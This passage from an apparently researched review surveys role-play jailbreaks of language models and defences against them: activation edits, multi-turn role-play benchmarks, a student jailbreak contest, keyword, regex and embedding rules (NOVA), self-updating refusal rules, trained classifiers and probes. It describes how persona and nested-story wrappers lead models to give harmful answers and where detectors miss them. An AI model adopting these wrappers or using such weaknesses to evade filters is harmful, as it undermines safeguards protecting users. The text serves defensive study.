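
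These figures are close to a best case because the researchers calculated the edit from the same requests they tested it on, tried many layers and strengths, and reported the most effective. The best settings usually added 1.5 to 3 times the missing difference. The test therefore shows that these hidden states can control refusal, but not how well the edit would work on new requests.

In a stricter test, the researchers calculated the edit from one set of requests and measured its effect on another. They countered one part of the wrapper at a time. To counter the scenario, for example, they shifted the hidden states towards their average when the scenario was absent. They applied the same shift to the harmless requests, which had the same wrapper. The table shows the effect of countering the scenario in prompts without a persona, averaged over two wrappers and two layers.

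| Model | Fall in harmful answers (points) | Rise in refusals of harmless requests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.5 | 33.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.7 | 87.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.2 | 0.3 |

The edit that prevented the most harm also did the most damage, making Gemma refuse nearly nine in ten harmless requests. In Qwen3, the edit did almost no damage but prevented little harm. When the prompt also contained a persona, the same kind of edit still worked well in Gemma but had almost no effect in Qwen3. The edit would be far too indiscriminate as a defence, and Chowdhury and colleagues don't present it as one.

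Refusals only partly measure the edit's effect on harmless requests, because the replies were often poor before the edit. With one wrapper, used without its persona, the judge rated 9.3% of Gemma's pre-edit replies to harmless requests as useful and 81.8% as repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. Some replies after the edit were more useful than the originals even though they refused, because they offered a safe alternative.

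The judge also labelled between 32% and 43% of the unedited replies to harmless requests as harmful answers. The researchers couldn't tell whether the wrappers had led the models to add dangerous material that nobody had requested, or whether the judge had mistaken defensive or technical writing for harmful help. If the judges in the earlier experiment made the same mistake, some of the answers they counted as harmful were harmless.

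A narrower edit seemed to avoid the extra refusals. Within each layer, components called attention heads carry information between tokens. In Llama, the researchers replaced the outputs of three heads in a single layer with those recorded from the same prompt without its scenario. Harmful answers fell by 56.2 points, while refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.4. Replacing the outputs of randomly chosen heads had no comparable effect.

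This test covered one wrapper, one test set and one model. Only 14.3% of the replies to harmless requests were useful before the change, so there was little useful behaviour to lose. Earlier analyses had already used at least 230 of the 258 request pairs. The method also needs a second run of the prompt with the scenario removed, which is hard to do in real use because nobody marks where the scenario begins and ends.

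### Personas that do not take over

If information about harm survives inside the model, it might also appear in the reasoning that some models write out before answering. Chowdhury and colleagues cite *Knowing-but-doing* (Qin and colleagues, 2026), which found that models in role-play can comply with a harmful request even when their written reasoning identifies the risk. Written reasoning and hidden states are different kinds of evidence, so neither finding proves the other, but both suggest that a model can detect that a request is harmful without refusing it.

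Reasoning didn't offer much protection in the safety-relay experiments either. Qwen3 gave harmful answers to 91.1% of wrapped AdvBench requests with its reasoning mode on and 97.4% with it off. On HarmBench, the rates were 87.9% with reasoning on and 87.5% with it off. The comparison is rough because Qwen3 was also allowed longer outputs in reasoning mode.

Research on acting ability suggests that a model's training still shows through in role-play, so the model does not fully become the character. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested how faithfully models portray characters ranging from benevolent figures to villains. The models were consistently worse at villains, and had most trouble with deceit, manipulation and selfishness. The paper attributes this to a conflict with safety training, which rewards honesty and helpfulness.

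Playing a character convincingly and refusing a request seem to be partly separate abilities. A model might play a burglar as implausibly polite and still describe a working method of burglary, so a model that avoids portraying cruelty may still give out dangerous information. This also fits the small effect of the persona alone in the wrapper experiments.

Roles can also make a model safer. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) gave models social roles such as a mother or a judge, on the theory that these roles carry both values and ways of applying them. With DeepSeek-V3, unsafe outputs on WildJailbreak fell from 81.4% to 3.6%. The method also used critics with assigned roles to improve the answers, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the answering model's role. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that role-play weakens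 refusal in general. A role's content and the instructions that come with it seem to matter more than role-play itself.

### Role-play over several turns

The experiments described so far used single prompts. *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 4,053 conversations of three to ten turns, in English and Chinese. Human writers played the user and steered each conversation using one of seven jailbreak methods, while GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM played the assistant. One method was role-play. Another used protective or beneficial scenarios to hide a harmful purpose, so the role-play category doesn't include every fictional or imagined setting.

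In a comparison of four of the stronger models, role-play was among the three most effective methods, alongside false arguments and requests that reverse their stated purpose. Gradual changes of topic and indirect references to earlier parts of the conversation had little effect. GLM4-9B and Yi-34B held up well against every method, while GPT-4o's notable weaknesses were to false arguments and purpose reversal, not role-play.

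The benchmark is better for comparing methods than for measuring how often role-play succeeds. Language models scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a conversation's final score was its lowest. Cao and colleagues counted a final score below 7 as a successful attack. Average scores in their main results ranged from 6.64 to 8.33, so many conversations probably fell close to the cut-off, and a slightly stricter or more lenient judge could change the success rates considerably. The judges agreed with five human experts more than 80% of the time on a sample of 100 conversations, which still leaves room for such shifts.

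The conversations were also less interactive than they appear. The researchers gave each tested model the same prepared history, including replies that other models had written earlier. This makes the test consistent, but a model that would have refused at the second turn may see a history in which it has already cooperated, whereas a real user would have to adapt to the refusal. The prepared history resembles the conversation mockups described earlier, except that the invented replies are in genuine assistant turns.

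### Larger models and more speakers

Most of the evidence about what happens inside the model comes from small open models and English prompts. Chowdhury and colleagues also tried one wrapper on Llama-3.1-70B, which is nearly nine times the size of the Llama they mainly studied. Harmful answers on AdvBench rose from 2.5% to 34.2%. The larger model seems to have resisted much better than the smaller one, refusing 64.8% of wrapped requests compared with 8.5%, though the two tests identified refusals differently. When it did give a harmful answer, its hidden states showed a pattern similar to the smaller model's, with a score that fell from 0.74 at the request to 0.07 at the start of the answer.

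The pattern also appeared with role-play prompts that language models had generated automatically, so it probably isn't specific to four wrappers written by one team. All the models tested are much weaker than the best commercial models of late 2026, and companies have since changed how they train models to refuse. The experiments give a plausible explanation of how role-play can work, but their success rates aren't a reliable estimate for current commercial models.

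The four main wrappers also cover only a narrow kind of fiction. Each gives the model one professional persona and asks for something like a work document. None is a scene between criminals, a conversation between simulated bots or a mockup with invented assistant turns. A scene with several speakers might separate the request from the reply more than a single persona does, or it might make no difference once the scenario and closing instructions are the same.

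A slightly modified wrapper experiment could test whether the number of speakers matters. Researchers would keep the request, setting and closing instructions fixed, then write one version of the scene with a single speaker and another with two. Without that comparison, they can't tell whether a staged conversation produces harmful answers because of the number of speakers or because of the rest of the wrapper.

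## Detection by written rules and named patterns

A pattern rule is a written condition on a prompt's words, structure or meaning, and a computer flags any prompt that meets it. Someone can write such a rule after reading a few staged conversations and describing what they have in common. An analyst can read a rule, see why it flagged a prompt and change it within minutes, which is much harder with a classifier that learns from examples. But people can only describe the forms they already know or can imagine.

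### Three ways to write a pattern

The simplest pattern is a keyword, an exact word or phrase such as "no rules". A regular expression, or regex, matches any text that fits a given format instead of fixed words. For example, a regex can match any name at the start of a line followed by a colon, which is how many scripts mark a speaker.

Both are fast and predictable and need little computing power, but they match a prompt's wording, not its purpose. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) gives examples of harmless prompts that could easily trip a keyword rule. One user tells the chatbot to act as "DAN", the "Do Anything Now" persona, then asks it to add up some figures. Another tells it to ignore nearly all the earlier prompts and asks about claiming back a taxi fare.

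A second method compares meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers), and texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The rule's author writes a short description of the pattern, and software scores each prompt's similarity to it, usually by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The rule matches if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

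If each vector had only two numbers, a description might be (4, 3) and a prompt (3, 4). Their inner product is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24 and each has length 5, so the cosine is 24 / 25 = 0.96. A less related prompt at (4, −3) would score (16 − 9) / 25 = 0.28. A threshold of 0.6 would match the first prompt but not the second. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, and different embedding models give different scores, so a threshold that suits one model may not suit another.

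The third method is to ask a language model a question about the prompt, such as whether it uses a fictional scene to get round a refusal. The model can process the whole prompt and may recognise a paraphrase that shares no wording with earlier jailbreaks. But this method is slower and more expensive, and it is much less readable, because an analyst can't tell from the question how the model will answer it.

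### How NOVA combines them

Security analysts have long used YARA, a language for writing rules that recognise malicious software by its contents. NOVA applies the same idea to prompts. *NOVA*, fr0gger's page for the project, describes an open-source system, then in beta, that supports all three methods within one rule.

A NOVA rule starts with a description of the rule and its author's name. The next three sections list keywords and regexes, descriptions to compare with the prompt by meaning, and questions for a language model. Each of these descriptions and questions has its own threshold. The last line, the condition, uses "and" and "or" to specify which matches are enough to flag a prompt.

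The choice between "and" and "or" largely determines how the rule behaves. NOVA's template joins the three methods with "or", so a single match flags the prompt. This catches paraphrases more easily, but a false match by any one method causes a false alarm. A blog post by dogesec, a security software company, shows a stricter rule for prompts that request code for running commands sent over a network. It requires the word "socket" and a match by either similarity of meaning or the language model.

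The company argues that NOVA rules still work when attackers reword a prompt, because two of the three methods don't depend on exact words. It reports no test of this, and its own example rule would miss a prompt that makes the same request without the word "socket", whatever the other two methods find. The similarity threshold in that rule is only 0.2, compared with 0.6 in NOVA's template, so the rule may depend heavily on the keyword.

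The same rule can also behave differently in different installations. *skill-veil-core 0.2.0*, a separate program that can run NOVA rules, needs an embedding model to compare meanings and a connection to a language model to answer the rule's questions. Without them, those parts of the rule don't run.

### One rule and four prompts

An invented rule for staged conversations shows how these choices work in practice. Its first version has two keyword patterns and flags a prompt only if both match:

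- at least two different speaker labels, each a name at the start of a line with a colon after it
- the phrase "no rules"

The second version replaces these with the description "a character who ignores every restriction" and the question of whether the prompt uses fiction to get an answer that a model would normally refuse. It flags a prompt only if the similarity score is at least 0.6 and the language model answers yes.

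This example uses four invented prompts, along with invented similarity scores and model answers. In the first, a drama teacher asks for help with a play about two burglars and includes a few sample lines labelled by speaker. The second is the same request, except that one burglar says there are "no rules" after midnight. The third is a familiar kind of jailbreak, a labelled conversation between an ordinary bot and one that has "no rules", with a forbidden question for them to discuss. The fourth keeps the jailbreak's scene and question but tells it as continuous prose and describes the second bot's freedom in different words.

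| Prompt | Two labels | "No rules" | Similarity | Model's answer | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School play | Yes | No | 0.25 | No | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| School play with "no rules" | Yes | Yes | 0.40 | No | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Known jailbreak | Yes | Yes | 0.80 | Yes | Flagged | Flagged |
| Paraphrased jailbreak | No | No | 0.70 | Yes | Not flagged | Flagged |

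The first version catches the known jailbreak, but it also flags a harmless play because of one line of dialogue, and it misses the paraphrase because neither pattern appears in it. With the question added as a third requirement, it would no longer flag the play but would still miss the paraphrase.

The second version gets all four right, but with these invented numbers the similarity threshold alone would separate the two plays from the two jailbreaks. A different school play, about a robot that breaks every rule, might score 0.7, the same as the paraphrased jailbreak. The result would then depend on the model's answer, and the written rule would mostly be a way to get another model's judgement.

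### What happened when researchers tested written rules

The rules in the example are invented, but tests of real ones have found similar problems. Maiorano (2026), in *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule*, built a program that turns successful simulated attacks into rules for searching a company's logs. The program chooses each rule from a library of templates by attack type. The first jailbreak templates contained only keywords, including the names of well-known personas and phrases such as "developer mode".

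These rules flagged none of 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. The requests were plain, with no role-play or other wrapper, so they contained no jailbreak wording. After Maiorano added 19 terms for harmful subjects and two regexes that paired an action with a harmful object, the rules flagged 30 of the 50.

That second result overstates how well the rules work, because Maiorano revised them after seeing them fail on AdvBench. The new terms included "identity theft" and "malware", both subjects of requests in that set. When Maiorano ran the same rules in a real log-search system, they flagged only 15 of the 50 requests, a drop Maiorano attributes to a workaround for the system's different handling of regexes. In that system, the rules also flagged 7 of 50 requests from HarmBench, which covers more subjects, and 2 of 26 harmless prompts. An earlier prototype had flagged a question about the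 history of computer viruses.

The experiment gives little evidence of how well rules catch role-play, since none of the harmful prompts used it. It shows that a list of jailbreak phrases and a list of harmful subjects catch different prompts. A detector with only the phrase list will miss blunt requests, which matters less if the main model refuses them anyway.

Once someone has found an example of a jailbreak, rules can quickly be extended to catch similar ones. One of the methods compared in *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write regexes. The researchers started with one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies, and a second model generated many variations on each example. The first model then revised its regexes to match these variations without matching a set of harmless prompts. Attack success on new prompts using the same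 strategies fell more than 15-fold.

The regexes did noticeably worse on modified versions of the strategies, such as those with a different cipher or a different task around the request. The performance of a guard model trained on the same examples dropped much less. The six strategies included ciphers, long lists of examples and requests nested inside another task, so the 15-fold figure doesn't measure performance on role-play.

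Comparing prompts by meaning seems more reliable. *GuardrailAgent* first measures how close a prompt is to the three most similar jailbreaks in a database. If that check doesn't flag it, a language model compares the prompt with short summaries of jailbreak strategies, which the system writes from research papers. When a flag on either the prompt or the reply counted as a detection, the system caught every prompt that used either of two fixed persona templates and 87.5% of those from WildJailbreak. For two attacks in which another model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, it caught 70.0% to 90.6%, depending on the attack and the model under attack.

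The researchers also replaced words with synonyms to make jailbreaks less similar to those in the database. More of the reworded jailbreaks got past the similarity check, but the detector as a whole caught slightly more than before, perhaps because the new wording made the strategy easier to recognise. Checking a prompt took 6.8 seconds on average, a noticeable delay in an ordinary chat, and almost all of that time was spent waiting for outside models.

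### A taxonomy as a list of patterns

A taxonomy of jailbreaks can also work as a set of written patterns, since each entry names a technique and describes it in a sentence or two. A language model can use these entries as instructions. Giarrusso and colleagues tested this on dialogues from a contest they ran at Sapienza University of Rome.

The contestants were 48 students on a master's course in AI and robotics. Each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small open model trained mainly on Italian and English, and they wrote mostly in Italian. Their nine tasks included getting the model to produce biased or dangerous material, invent facts and reveal a secret word. The contest produced 1,364 dialogues, of which 185 succeeded.

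The researchers labelled each dialogue by hand with every technique it used. Their taxonomy has seven families, covering impersonation and fiction, false claims of special privileges, persuasion, overloading the model, disguised text, conflicting goals, and planting false or harmful material earlier in the conversation. The first family contains role-play, requests set inside a story or joke, and scenarios that make a request seem innocent, such as a research project or a game.

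Impersonation and fiction appeared in 696 dialogues, or 51.0%, more than any other family of techniques. Of these, 15.1% succeeded, compared with 6.4% of the 110 dialogues with no recognisable technique. Most dialogues combined several techniques and some tasks were much easier than others, so this gap doesn't show how much fiction improved the students' chances. Students combined role-play with other techniques 331 times, and in 240 of those cases the character was an imaginary AI.

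The detection test described earlier used the 91 successful jailbreak dialogues that remained after the researchers removed attacks on the system's own instructions. GPT-5 recognised 58 of them whether or not its instructions included the taxonomy. It recognised another 13 only with the taxonomy and 2 only without it, and it missed the remaining 18 either way.

GPT-5 was much worse at naming the techniques that were about to work. The researchers matched its answers to the taxonomy and calculated recall, the share of the correct labels it found, averaged over the dialogues.

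| Level of the taxonomy | Recall without the taxonomy | Recall with it |
|---|---|---|
| Seven broad families | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Techniques within families | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Finer variants | 0.17 | 0.23 |

GPT-5 could often tell that a user was attempting a jailbreak but not which technique they were using. Giving it a list of definitions raised recall only from 0.22 to 0.26, even for the broad families of techniques. Some of the difficulty may come from the task itself, since even an expert might struggle to say which of several overlapping techniques was about to work.

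The test also favoured the taxonomy, because the researchers had refined it using dialogues from the same contest. The taxonomy might help less with attacks from elsewhere. The results aren't broken down by family, so they don't show whether GPT-5 recognised role-play more easily than the other techniques.

### Rules that a system writes for itself

Attackers eventually find ways round a fixed taxonomy. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) describes a system that adds a new rule whenever a jailbreak succeeds. Each rule describes the wrapper, not the harmful subject, so a rule learned from one request should apply to any other in the same wrapper.

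The system starts with no rules and handles each prompt in the same sequence:

1. A language model labels the prompt's wrapper. It can reuse a label from an existing rule, answer "other" for a wrapper that fits none of them, or answer "benign" if it finds no jailbreak wrapper.
2. The system retrieves up to two rules that match the label. If none has that label, it looks for rules about similar methods.
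3. A second step decides whether to answer normally, refuse gently or refuse outright, and the main model replies accordingly.
4. A judge scores the reply for harm from 1 to 10. If the score is 7 or more and the prompt wasn't labelled benign, the system writes a new rule, unless it already has an equivalent one.

One rule in the paper, labelled "roleplay-nested-persona", requires the model to refuse when a prompt uses layers of characters, each inventing further characters, to get harmful instructions. The rule came from DeepInception, an attack that puts a request inside a story within a story.

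Hu and Hooi tested the system against that attack using harmful requests from AdvBench. All three models refused every request when asked plainly. The table gives the share of wrapped requests that got a harmful answer. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, while the system uses a different model as its own judge.

| Model | No defence | Fixed safety instruction | Self-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
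| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.6% | 10.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0% | 22.5% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 25.7% | 21.3% | 0.1% |

The rules worked far better than a general instruction to refuse harmful requests, but they weren't always the best defence. On Qwen2.5-7B, two other methods that Hu and Hooi tried each cut this attack's success rate to 1%, although one of them did badly against two of the other three kinds of attack. The Gemini figure is puzzling, since one success among AdvBench's 520 requests would already be 0.2%.

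The experiment suited this kind of defence because the researchers tested each kind of attack separately, starting with no rules and sending prompt after prompt in the same basic wrapper. On Gemini, harmful answers fell almost to zero after the first 20 prompts. In real use, attacks would arrive mixed with one another and with ordinary requests, and some wrappers might appear only once. Hu and Hooi write that the system also withstands prompts that combine several wrappers, but they give no success rates for that test.

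The system adds a rule only after an attack has succeeded and its own judge has detected the failure. If a harmful answer scores 6, or the first step has labelled the prompt benign, the system adds no rule and the same wrapper can work again.

More rules also meant more mistaken refusals. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, Qwen2.5-7B refused 3.6% with no rules and 9.6% once the system had learned from all four kinds of attack. Hu and Hooi attribute the increase to the labelling step, which mistook phrases such as "kill a process" for attacks, rather than to the growing set of rules. But a wrong label has little effect when there are no rules to apply, so the two causes are hard to separate. A request for a play within a play could also be refused by mistake, since it resembles the story within a story that the rule describes.

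### Fast updates and unfamiliar forms

Written rules are most useful just after a new jailbreak starts to spread. An analyst can add a rule the same day, share it with other companies and delete it if it blocks too many ordinary prompts. Rules work well against copied personas because thousands of people may use nearly the same text. *GuardrailAgent* caught its two fixed templates every time, and when it started with an empty database, it needed only a few examples to do nearly as well.

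Someone still has to notice the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues point out that a quick response is a reasonable strategy when each failure does little harm, but may be inadequate when a single answer could do great harm. Publishing the rules also helps attackers, who can read them and see which words to avoid.

Rare jailbreaks are a bigger problem than famous ones because nobody is likely to write and maintain a keyword rule for each of the many small groups in the public forums, or for each of the thousands of clusters of tactics in the chat logs. Broader rules based on meaning could cover many of them at once, but these rules depend more on an embedding model or a language model and are harder to check by reading.

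A regex for speaker labels in staged conversations might be more useful to researchers than to anyone running a chatbot. As a detector, it would flag many ordinary scripts. But researchers could run it on existing jailbreak collections to estimate roughly how many prompts have several speakers, a count that is still missing. The estimate would probably be too low, because the regex would miss scenes written as prose.

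Nobody appears to have published an independent test of how much NOVA's public rules catch. The official set, Nova-Hunting's *Nova Rules Collection*, includes rules for jailbreaks, hidden characters and the methods of particular hacking groups, but gives no detection or false positive rates. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) mention NOVA as a way to combine existing detection methods and warn that those methods often work poorly on unfamiliar data, but their experiments don't test NOVA's rules.

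Such a test wouldn't be difficult to design. Researchers could take the rules as they stood on a given date and run them on jailbreaks that first appeared later, along with a large sample of ordinary prompts that includes plays, stories and games. They would need to publish the embedding model, language model and thresholds they used, because changing any of these can change a rule's results. Reporting results separately for personas, scenes with several speakers and simulated bots would show whether the rules recognise staged conversations in general or only the kinds the rule writers had already seen.

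## Trained classifiers and their results on familiar data

Researchers train a classifier on a large set of labelled prompts. Training finds numerical patterns that separate jailbreaks from other prompts, so the classifier needs no written description of a jailbreak and can flag wording that no rule writer thought of. Its results depend heavily on which prompts the researchers collected and how they labelled them.

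### From labelled prompts to a threshold

Each prompt in the training set has a label, usually 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for a harmless prompt. People sometimes assign the labels by hand. More often, they infer the label from the forum where the prompt appeared, or have a language model assign it.

Another program then turns each prompt into a vector. This can be an embedding, as in the pattern rules that compare meanings, or it can come from a language model's hidden states. One of the simplest classifiers, logistic regression, multiplies each number in the vector z by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

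p = σ(w · z + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Suppose a prompt's vector is (0.8, 0.3), the weights are (3, −1) and b is −1. The total is 2.4 − 0.3 − 1 = 1.1, which gives a score of 0.75.

The training program calculates a number called the loss, which measures how wrong each score is. For a score p, the loss is −ln p if the prompt is a jailbreak and −ln(1 − p) if it is harmless. A score of 0.75 gives a loss of 0.29 for a jailbreak and 1.39 for a harmless prompt. The program adjusts the weights and the constant in many small steps to reduce the average loss over the training set.

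The researchers then choose a threshold, normally by trying several on a separate validation set. The example prompt counts as a jailbreak at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. Finally, they measure performance on a third group of prompts, the test set.

If all three groups come from the same collection, the test data is familiar. The classifier hasn't trained on the exact test prompts, but it may well have trained on very similar ones, such as prompts that use another version of the same persona.

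### Classifiers that use text embeddings

Galinkin and Sablotny (2024), two researchers at Nvidia, tested this approach when most public detectors were still weak. In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, they combined the forum prompts of Shen and colleagues with 1,306 prompts from a public dataset by Jack Hao and 126 automatically generated jailbreaks. After removing duplicates, they had 1,580 jailbreaks and 15,505 harmless prompts. They kept a fifth of the data for testing.

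Their best detector used an embedding model from the company Snowflake to turn each prompt into 768 numbers, then classified the prompt with a random forest of 100 decision trees. Each tree applies a branching series of yes-or-no tests to those numbers, and the forest combines the trees' results. They compared it with PromptGuard, a public detector from Meta, and with a simpler method that copies the label of the most similar prompt in a database.

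| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 78.1% | 0.9% | 0.83 |
| Most similar stored prompt | 88.0% | 3.1% | 0.79 |
| PromptGuard | 87.8% | 19.7% | 0.45 |

The random forest had the best F1 because it produced few false alarms, but it missed more than a fifth of the jailbreaks. PromptGuard caught more jailbreaks but wrongly flagged about one in five harmless prompts. The comparison favours the first two detectors because both relied on prompts from the same collection as the test prompts.

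The random forest did much better on JailbreakHub than on the held-out prompts, detecting 95.7% of jailbreaks with a false positive rate of 0.4%. Galinkin and Sablotny consider this the most realistic of their tests, but JailbreakHub contains the prompts of Shen and colleagues, which made up most of the training data. The detector had probably trained on many of the test prompts, which would explain the better result.

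The training set may also include some jailbreaks twice, once labelled as jailbreaks and once as harmless. The paper lists 15,140 harmless prompts from Shen and colleagues, but that is the size of their whole collection, including its 1,405 jailbreaks.

More recent work changes the embedding model as well as the classifier. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, retrained a general-purpose embedding model on pairs of prompts. Two harmful prompts make a matching pair, as do two harmless ones, while one of each makes a mismatched pair. The training loss is

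L = ln(1 + Σ exp[λ(sₙ − sₚ)])

where sₚ is the cosine similarity of a matching pair, sₙ is that of a mismatched pair, and λ controls how much the differences matter. The sum covers every combination of a matching and a mismatched pair in a batch. If λ is 10, a matching pair at 0.8 and a mismatched pair at 0.3 add only e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, to the sum. With the similarities swapped, they add e⁵, or about 148. Training therefore moves harmful prompts closer to one another and further from harmless ones.

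Qiu and Li then tried two ways of classifying the new embeddings. One was logistic regression. The other needs no further training and uses prototypes, each the average of a group of similar prompts. They sorted the harmful prompts into between 4 and 12 groups and did the same for the harmless ones. A new prompt's score depends on its distance to the nearest harmful prototype, d_h, and the nearest harmless one, d_b:

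p = exp(−d_h / T) / [exp(−d_h / T) + exp(−d_b / T)]

The constant T controls how sharply the score responds to the distances. If d_h is 0.2, d_b is 0.5 and T is 0.5, the score is 0.670 / (0.670 + 0.368), or about 0.65, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the prompt.

Both methods did well on 12,006 test prompts from WildJailbreak after training on other prompts from the same dataset.

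| | Accuracy | Detection rate | False positive rate | AUC | Labelled prompts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 95.5% | 95.5% | 4.4% | 0.991 | 47,994 |
| Prototypes | 95.2% | 95.3% | 4.9% | 0.990 | 11,994 |

Accuracy is the share of all prompts that a detector labels correctly. The two methods are almost equally accurate here. Most of the prototypes' success comes from the retrained embeddings, since the prototypes were only 78.7% accurate with the original embedding model.

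This test is harder in one respect than the one from 2024, because nearly half of the prompts are WildJailbreak's harmless lookalikes and the rest are harmful requests in a similar form. A detector that flagged every persona or fictional scene would do badly, so the retrained embeddings must capture something about harm as well as form.

The test prompts are still similar to the training prompts. Language models wrote both sets using the same list of tactics. WildJailbreak also has far more jailbreaks than direct harmful requests, so many of its jailbreaks are probably rewrites of the same requests. Qiu and Li report keeping prompts with the same goal together when they divided a different dataset, but not when they divided this one. Versions of one request could therefore be in both the training and test sets.

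For comparison, Llama Guard 3-8B, a guard model from Meta, scored 71.2% on the same test prompts without being retrained. Some of the 24-point gap may reflect a better method, but much of it presumably comes from training on WildJailbreak.

### A guard model with a label for role-play

Most guard models are language models with billions of parameters, and they write out a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". GLiGuard, by Zaratiana and colleagues, has 0.3 billion parameters and computes a score for each possible label in a single pass instead of generating text.

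GLiGuard's input starts with a list of tasks and their labels in ordinary words, followed by the prompt. A marker token comes before each label. GLiGuard processes the list and the prompt together, so the hidden state at each marker contains information about both the label and the prompt. A small network turns each hidden state into a score. For prompt safety, GLiGuard outputs "safe" or "unsafe", whichever scores higher. For harm categories and jailbreak strategies, it gives each label its own probability and outputs every label whose probability is at least 0.5.

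The training prompts came from the WildGuardTrain dataset, which already labelled each one safe or unsafe. GPT-4.1 added the harm categories and strategy labels, but gave each unsafe prompt only one strategy, even though GLiGuard can output several. This probably discards a lot of information, since the jailbreaks from chat logs combined about six tactics on average. The strategy labels also overlap. A prompt in which two characters in a play discuss an imaginary crime might reasonably go under "Roleplay Bypass" or "Hypothetical Bypass".

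GLiGuard averaged an F1 of 87.7% on five sets of prompts, while the best of the six larger models it was compared with averaged 89.4%. On the test set that accompanies its training data, GLiGuard scored 87.5%, slightly below the 88.9% of WildGuard, which is more than 20 times its size and comes from the makers of the dataset. GLiGuard checked a short prompt in 26 milliseconds, while an 8-billion-parameter guard took 426.

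These scores measure how well it separates safe from unsafe prompts, not how well it recognises role-play. Zaratiana and colleagues don't score the strategy labels separately, but they tested whether the labels improve the safety verdict. In this test, a prompt counted as unsafe if any of the outputs in use flagged it. The table shows F1 on three of the five sets and the average over all five.

| Outputs in use | OpenAI Moderation | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Average of five sets |
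|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 73.0% | 95.8% | 87.4% | 87.0% |
| Safety and harm category | 69.0% | 99.0% | 87.5% | 87.7% |
| Safety and jailbreak strategy | 70.3% | 98.5% | 87.3% | 87.2% |
| All three | 66.9% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 87.3% |

The strategy labels helped on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but caused more false alarms on OpenAI's moderation set. They made almost no difference on WildGuardTest. The researchers therefore left them out of GLiGuard's default verdict, so a prompt labelled "Roleplay Bypass" can still pass as safe.

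Qiu and Li had a similar problem when they tried to make their embedding model separate groups of harmful prompts. On a related dataset, the groups became much more distinct, but the accuracy of the prototypes fell from 94.1% to 91.2%. Sorting harmful prompts into kinds is a different task from telling them apart from harmless ones, and training a detector for one can make it worse at the other.

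Zaratiana and colleagues found GLiGuard's misses on fiction and personas by reading a sample of its errors, so they don't give a miss rate for fiction. One missed prompt cast the model as a novelist writing a thriller about a programmer, and another followed a named character through an imaginary digital world. They suggest that a long, polished narrative dilutes the signs of harm, and they name this as GLiGuard's main weakness in catching harmful prompts. Many of the other apparent errors came from debatable labels in the test sets, which marked a figurative question about wiping out the competition as harmful, for example.

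### Probes that use internal activations

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained probes on eight open models. Some were base models with no safety training, others were trained to follow instructions, and one had been edited to remove its refusal training.

For each layer of a model, they stacked the hidden states of all the prompts into a three-dimensional block of numbers. One dimension is the prompt, another is the position of the token in the prompt, and the last is the position of the number in the hidden state. They then approximated the block X as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

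X(i, t, k) ≈ Σ aᵣ(i) × bᵣ(t) × cᵣ(k), for r = 1 to 20

Here i is the prompt, t the token and k the position in the hidden state. If one pattern has the value 2 for a prompt, 0.5 for a token and 3 for a position, it adds 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3 to that entry in the block. The method reduces each prompt to its 20 values of a, and a small classifier predicts from these whether the prompt is a jailbreak.

The probes achieved high F1 scores on all eight models, often from the early layers onwards. Kadali and Papalexakis take this as evidence that a model encodes an attacker's intent soon after it starts processing a prompt. A simpler explanation is that the jailbreaks in their data differ from the harmless prompts in length, vocabulary and format. Even a base model with no training to refuse would represent those differences, and the probes worked on base models too. Chowdhury and colleagues used matched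 pairs of requests, which are better evidence about harm itself.

The researchers trained the probes on Jack Hao's dataset, whose jailbreaks come from the collection by Shen and colleagues, and took 200 test prompts directly from the same collection. They describe the training and test sets as distinct, but the collection contains many close copies of popular personas, so removing exact duplicates wouldn't make the test prompts unfamiliar.

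They used those 200 prompts to test a way of blocking jailbreaks. The model skipped any layer where a probe gave the prompt more than a 70% chance of being a jailbreak. The method stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks on the model without refusal training, while 94 of 100 harmless prompts still got a normal answer. A jailbreak counted as stopped even if the model's reply was garbled or cut off, so 78% is not a detection rate.

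Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked used personas or role-play. Kadali and Papalexakis suggest that such prompts repeat their instructions so often that they still have some effect when the model skips a few layers. This explanation may be right, but personas and role-play are also among the main kinds of jailbreak in both datasets, so most of the 78 blocked prompts may have used them too. If so, role-play was no harder to block than other kinds of jailbreak.

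### Overall scores can hide weak spots

All of these detectors were trained on some role-play, but none of the studies gives a detection rate for it. Galinkin and Sablotny report results only for whole datasets, as do Qiu and Li. GLiGuard has a role-play label but no separate score for it. Kadali and Papalexakis describe the role-play prompts that got through but don't say how many were blocked.

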